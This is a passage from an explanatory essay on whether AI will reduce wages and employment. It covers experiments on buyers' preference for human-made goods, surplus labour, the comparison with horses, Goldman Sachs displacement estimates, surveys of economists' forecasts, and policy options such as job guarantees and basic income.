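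A further difficulty, Patel argues, is that people who sell services to each other also spend part of their pay on machine-made goods, and that money goes to the owners of machines. It returns to workers only if the owners buy human services. If they reinvest it in more machines, workers' share shrinks. Trammell adds that people who never lose interest in accumulating wealth will save more than others and eventually own most of the wealth.

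### What experiments have found

In an experiment that Imas describes, people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy, compared with 21% for an AI-generated one. He told Patel that people valued a one-off human print much more than an AI one, but its price fell a lot when they learned there were 500 copies. This suggests that customers will pay a premium for something personal or rare, but it is less encouraging for human work that sells in large numbers.

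Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026) tested the preference more directly, with real money. They paid people to design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and had AI design others by itself. In three studies with 1,025 participants, buyers said how much they would pay to play each game for about a minute. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. Games by professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers, also did worse than the AI's, although the AI worked from a single prompt and could not test its games.

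The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game and left others to guess. Buyers who knew paid 6.0 cents more for AI-designed games and buyers who did not know paid 6.8 cents more, so the two groups did not differ meaningfully. Buyers could not tell which games were human-made, and knowing that a person would receive the money made no difference either. Amateur designers had expected buyers to pay 9 cents more for their games than for the AI's, and professionals had expected 17 cents more.

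This is good evidence that people don't always pay extra for human involvement in a product. But players have no contact with a game's maker, and all the human designers had used AI to write the code. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether patients would pay more for a human nurse, which matters much more for employment. Imas himself complains that, for most jobs, nobody has collected the data needed to tell whether people would pay more for a human.

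### Jobs reserved by law or custom

People might also keep some work because laws, professional rules or traditions require a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will stay valuable as checkers of last resort, because AI output that nobody has checked can create legal liability. It calls this advantage precarious, since AI will get better at checking too. Trammell expects licensing rules and human control of courts and legislatures to be temporary. He thinks political systems run by AI will be more efficient and tend to displace those run by people.

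Religious custom may sustain demand for human labour for longer. Benzell gives the example of a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of a hereditary priesthood. Fradkin replied that one could imagine a virtual priest, and Benzell answered that human rabbis would decide whether that counted. Such customs could keep the labour share above zero, but the sums are tiny.

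The cost of compute does not limit pay in a job reserved for people, because the employer cannot use a machine. Pay depends instead on how much customers will spend and how many people may do the work. Suppose customers spend 10 billion a year on a service that only people may provide. If a licence limits the work to 100,000 people, they can earn up to 100,000 each on average. If 10 million people who have lost other jobs share the work, the average is at most 1,000. Reserving work for people can therefore support wages in general only if there is enough of it to occupy most of the people who want it.

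## Whether there could be more workers than the economy has use for

When an hour of work loses value, the worker may earn less or find no job at all. The outcome depends on how low pay can fall before the worker refuses it, the employer is unwilling to offer it or the law forbids it.

### What surplus labour is

Surplus labour means people who are willing to work but whose extra output is worth less than the lowest wage they can accept or the legal minimum. An economy with surplus labour still has plenty of useful work to do, but none of it would pay these people enough to live on.

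Arthur Lewis, in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), described a surplus of workers in poor countries. Suppose five members of a family farm a plot that yields 100 units of food, and four of them could harvest just as much. The fifth adds nothing but still eats 20, because the family shares. A factory can hire that person for a little more than 20, and can keep hiring at that wage while other farms have workers to spare. Wages therefore stay flat until industry has absorbed the surplus. Lewis's surplus came from a shortage of capital, so investment could end it. If AI created a surplus, machines would be plentiful and would compete with people, so more investment might not help.

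In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) used "technological unemployment" for joblessness that arises when people learn to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought the problem would be temporary. He expected living standards in rich countries to rise between fourfold and eightfold in a century, and people to share out the remaining work, each working perhaps 15 hours a week.

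Several other kinds of idleness look like surplus labour in the statistics:

| | Why people are not working | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus labour | Their work is worth less than the lowest possible wage, even in a boom | More valuable work or a lower wage floor |
| Cyclical unemployment | Customers are spending too little | A recovery |
| Temporary mismatch | Suitable jobs exist, but people lack the skills, live elsewhere or are still looking | Time, training or moving |
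| Chosen leisure | They can afford free time and prefer it | Nothing needs to change |

Surplus workers would take their old jobs back at the old wage, unlike people who have chosen leisure. So far, people have chosen less leisure as they have grown richer than Keynes expected. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* says that living standards have risen about as much as he predicted, but that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the gains after that.

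### How a wage floor turns low value into joblessness

Suppose the work of 100 people is worth between 10 and 30 an hour, spread evenly, and the minimum wage is 12. Ten of them cannot find a job. AI then lowers the value of everyone's work by the same percentage:

| Fall in the value of work | Value of an hour's work | People worth less than 12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 30 | 10 |
| 20% | 8 to 24 | 25 |
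| 40% | 6 to 18 | 50 |
| 60% | 4 to 12 | 100 |

The first fall of 20% puts 15 more people out of work, and the step from 40% to 60% puts out 50.

The example assumes that one person's departure does not make anyone else's work more valuable. In the workshop, departures did raise the value of the remaining workers' labour, because each had more machinery, so a 4% fall in the value of labour eliminated only about 8% of the jobs. But in Restrepo's long run, an hour of work is worth the compute it saves, however many people are working. Departures would then not lift the others above the floor.

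Abolishing the minimum wage would not always help. Say a parent's work is worth 11 an hour, or 88 for an eight-hour day. Travel costs 10 and childcare 50, which leaves 28. If taking the job also means losing a benefit of 35 a day, working leaves the parent 7 a day worse off. A wage subsidy of 1 an hour would add 8 a day, which more than covers that loss.

### The comparison with horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink, as the role of horses had when tractors arrived. According to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and then fell to about 3 million by 1960.

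Some of this carries over to people. Railways replaced horses for long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but the extra freight had to be carted to and from the stations, so demand for horses rose. Demand fell when engines took over the carting and ploughing as well. Wages rise and fall in the same way in Korinek and Suh's model. A horse's work also had to be worth at least the cost of its feed and stabling. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, but once their work was worth less than their keep, owners stopped breeding them.

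Other features don't carry over:

- **Skills.** Horses mostly sold pulling power. A person who loses drafting work to software may still be able to nurse or repair things. This advantage shrinks as AI and robots become more general.
- **Ownership.** People can own the machines that replace them, which protects their income but not their jobs, and only if ownership is widespread.
- **Votes.** People can vote for subsidies, benefits or reserved jobs.
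- **Spending.** People are customers as well as workers, but without an income they can't buy much. Horses were large consumers too, since farmers gave a good part of American cropland to growing their feed, and it did not keep them in work.
- **Numbers.** The horse surplus disappeared because the horses did. A human surplus would consist of people who still need to live, which makes the human case worse.

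The United States now has more than six million horses, mostly because people like riding them. This is loosely similar to the demand for work that customers want a person to do.

Goldman Sachs considered the comparison in January 2026 and largely rejected it, according to Faster, Please!'s *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*. The bank estimated that AI could automate a quarter of American work hours and that 6% to 7% of jobs would disappear in the process, as Fortune (2026) reported. But that estimate leaves three quarters of working hours to people, and Leontief worried about machines that leave much less.

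### The argument for a lasting surplus

The case for a permanent surplus needs four premises:

1. AI becomes cheaper than people at most tasks.
2. Demand does not absorb the workers this frees.
3. New tasks for people are few, or AI soon takes them over.
4. Wages and institutions do not adjust enough to keep people in work.

**AI becomes cheaper than people.** AI must do a task, including any checking, for less than the lowest wage a person could accept. The main reason to doubt this will happen is that compute is scarce. Better models have already pushed up the rent on chips, so the cost of AI labour can rise as AI improves. But a better model also gets more done in an hour of chip time, so the relevant measure is the cost of a finished task. The premise would fail if that cost stopped falling while still above human pay, or if robots stayed more expensive than people in care, repairs and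 building.

**Demand does not absorb the workers.** In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) thinks that forecasts of very fast growth combined with mass unemployment fail to explain what all the extra output would be for. One answer is that the owners of machines could spend their income on more data centres, bigger houses and medical research, none of which would have to employ many people. Keynes thought that people's absolute needs have a limit but that their desire to outdo others may not. Outdoing others creates jobs only if it involves hiring people, such as a private chef, and a yacht built by robots may serve the same purpose.

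The idea that there could be too many workers would look wrong if displaced workers moved into teaching, care and hospitality in large numbers without big pay cuts. So far, demand for workers seems to have absorbed part of the job losses. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimates that AI reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, after counting the jobs gained where AI makes workers more productive.

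**New tasks are few or soon automated.** Two centuries of new occupations are evidence against this premise, but none of those earlier technologies could learn a new job from a description. The AI boom has also created work. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank compared 208,000 job cuts that employers have blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. Those construction jobs depend on the building boom, though, and few laid-off copywriters have the skills for them. Better evidence against the premise would be an occupation created by AI that still employed many people, at good pay, ten years after it appeared.

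The argument that there could be more workers than the economy has use for assumes that wages and institutions do not adjust. Keynes proposed sharing out the remaining work. If the economy needs 20% fewer hours, cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32 keeps everyone employed, though hourly pay must rise by 25% to keep weekly pay the same. This works if each hour of work is still valuable, but it does little when an hour is worth 5 and the wage floor is 12, because a shorter week doesn't make each hour worth more. Governments can still subsidise wages, create jobs or reserve them for people, and they are under some pressure to act. *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (ABC News, 2026) reports that hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects in July 2026. If pay in occupations exposed to AI fell while employment of people aged 25 to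 54 held steady, wages would be adjusting and the assumption would be wrong.

A lasting surplus requires all four premises to be true. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of a surplus would be about 13%. They are not independent, because AI that is cheap and general enough to satisfy the first premise also makes the second and third more likely. The fourth depends largely on what voters and governments decide.

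### People who have already lost exposed jobs

If a surplus of workers were forming, people who lost jobs exposed to AI should struggle to find other work. The most direct evidence is a Goldman Sachs note from October 2026, which found that people who had lost such jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find a new one than other displaced workers, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

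The data come from a US government survey that, every two years, asks people who lost a job involuntarily in the previous three years what happened next. Goldman used responses from more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The source is sound, but the newest results are less reliable. The latest survey took place in January 2026, when very few people who had lost a job in 2025 had gone a full year without one, so the one-year figure must rest on a small group or on extrapolation. People who lost a job exposed to AI may also have lost it for other reasons. And the survey leaves out people who never got a first job, the group in which payroll records show the damage.

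The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that, among all workers, 3.3 million lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. That is 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. By January 2026, 66.1% were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had stopped looking or retired. Of those who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. The earlier group was looking for work during the hiring boom after the pandemic, so part of the deterioration is a return to normal.

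Goldman's longer study, which goes back to 1979, found that workers who lost jobs to technology had slower real earnings growth for years than other displaced workers, and a persistently higher risk of losing work again. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others. The displaced workers mostly found work again, at lower pay, which fits a slow and costly mismatch between workers and jobs better than a surplus of workers.

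*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, also points to slower job-finding, rather than more job losses, as the reason unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. SIEPR's figures, however, show unemployment rising slightly less in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The choice of exposure measure may explain the disagreement, since Brookings notes that the measures do not entirely agree. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, describes the effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed.

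### How large a displacement, and when

A week before its note on displaced workers, Goldman published a new estimate that AI might displace up to 9% of workers. Zhao Ying explains the method in a 2026 article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In past data, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology raised total job losses by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. It also raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points at the peak of the effect, which faded after about two years. Goldman expects AI to eventually raise productivity by 15%, and multiplying 15 by 0.6 gives the upper estimate of 9%.

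The rise in unemployment depends heavily on the speed of change. If the 15% gain arrived at once, unemployment would rise by 4.5 to 6 percentage points. If it arrived evenly over ten years, each year's gain would add about half a point, and because the effects fade within two years, unemployment would be around one point higher throughout. But the method cannot detect a lasting surplus of workers, because it extrapolates from technologies whose effects on unemployment faded and so assumes that AI's will too.

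In 25 occupations that earlier technologies hit hard, including typists, travel agents and bank tellers, employment fell by an average of 25% in five years. Most of the fall came from people leaving or losing their jobs, and less from slower hiring. With AI, slower hiring has so far mattered more. This may be because firms tend to save automation layoffs for a downturn, which *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports as a Goldman finding.

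Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a survey of macroeconomists in which the most common answer for when the next American recession will start was 2029 or later, and the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. In such a recession, cyclical unemployment and displacement by AI would arrive together, and nobody could tell them apart until the recovery. Workers who still could not find jobs after spending had returned to normal would be the evidence of a surplus.

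### What economists forecast

The fullest survey of expert opinion ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public what AI would do to the American economy. They described three scenarios, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked for forecasts for each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

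The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall to AI, which amounts to around 10 million jobs, or roughly one worker in 16. So even if AI beats people at most tasks, the typical economist expects nearly everyone who would otherwise work to keep working.

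That is hard to reconcile with the models in which wages collapse near full automation, and economists differ widely, with an 80% range for 2050 of 45.5% to 61%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve, so knowing that AI is advancing quickly won't settle the dispute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years.

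The economists answered when AI agents were only beginning to spread, so some might now consider the rapid scenario more likely. Such forecasters also rely on historical trends, which is usually wise but works badly for something unprecedented.

### Whether ageing will use up the surplus

Populations in rich countries are ageing, so the supply of workers may shrink as AI reduces the need for them. If AI did the work of 6 people in every 100 and 6 retired without replacement, there would be no surplus workers. When the economists made forecasts without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, they expected labour force participation to fall to 58% by 2050. Karger and colleagues call the declines consistent with demographic change, but ageing can't be the whole explanation, because the Congressional Budget Office expects 62.2% and its projections already account for ageing.

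Employers currently complain more of a shortage of workers than of a surplus. NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), a September poll of 151 American business economists, lists labour constraints among the forces shaping the outlook for inflation and growth.

Ageing offsets displacement less than the arithmetic suggests. Firms that are short of workers have more reason to automate, so an ageing workforce can itself cause displacement. Older workers also find it harder to move to new jobs. Official figures reported by Lichtenberg show that 72.9% of long-serving workers under 55 who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 were back in work at the start of 2026, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Ageing helps while firms still need people alongside machines, but if the value of an hour's work came to depend only on the compute it saves, a smaller workforce would earn no more per hour than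 a large one.

### Jobs or cash

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, argues in *On AI* (2026) that governments should respond to large job losses by creating jobs. He objects to universal basic income, which pays everyone the same sum, and to "AI dividends" from publicly held shares in AI companies. He says these plans undervalue the purpose and companionship that work provides and would use up money that could fund jobs. He also says they overlook how full employment raises pay, because workers with several offers can bargain. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for work in areas such as care and education. Representative Greg Casar makes a similar case in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026).

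Sperling takes as his model the New Deal, the American programme of public works and relief in the 1930s. Aides told President Roosevelt that sending cheques to the unemployed could cost less than employing them, but he chose jobs anyway. Sperling cites research finding that people who took part in the Civilian Conservation Corps, one of the schemes, earned 4.6% more over their lives. But unemployment in 1933, at 24.9%, was mostly cyclical. The schemes kept people in practice until private employers wanted them again, which would not happen in a lasting surplus of workers.

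Whether a public job costs less than a cash payment depends on the value of what the worker produces. Suppose a care job pays 12 an hour, supervision and materials cost 5, and the care is worth 10 to the people who receive it. The net cost to society is 7, compared with 12 to give the worker the same income in cash. If AI could provide equally good care for 3, the worker's care would be worth only 3, and the net cost of the job would rise to 14. Cash would then be cheaper, unless patients prefer a person or the worker values the work for its own sake.

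Sperling gives evidence that people who are unemployed for a long time have worse health, more divorces and higher mortality. But they have also lost income, and most of their neighbours still work, so it is unclear how much of the harm would remain if many people were out of work and had a secure income.

Matt Bruenig, who writes on welfare policy, sees less need for anything new. At any time most Americans don't have a job, because they are children, pensioners, carers or students, and the welfare state already supports many of them. His *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026) argues that the same tools could deal with any amount of unemployment from AI, and that a more productive economy makes them easier to afford. He is right about total resources, but collecting the money is harder. Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, and Karger and colleagues cite research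 suggesting that automation erodes that tax base, so a welfare state that supported many more people would have to tax the owners of machines.

The experts and the public want different things:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation | 71.8% | – |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% |

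The economists expected retraining to bring about 2.76 million more people into the labour force if AI advanced rapidly, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. They expected a basic income to lower participation by 2 percentage points. Karger and colleagues also cite a study of an American scheme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade, which found that the scheme shortened unemployment by more than three months and raised total earnings by over $18,000. However, retraining helps only when workers lack the skills for available jobs, and it would do little if there were more workers than the economy had use for.

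Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs suggest a way to combine the two approaches in a 2022 paper that Karger and colleagues describe. They argue that a government trying to maximise total wellbeing would phase work out gradually, starting with people whose work is worth little and who don't much value having a job for its own sake. Those people would receive cash first, while others kept their jobs for as long as the work was worth doing. Officials would find it hard to know who would miss their job, but people could decide for themselves if they were offered a choice between cash and a subsidised job.
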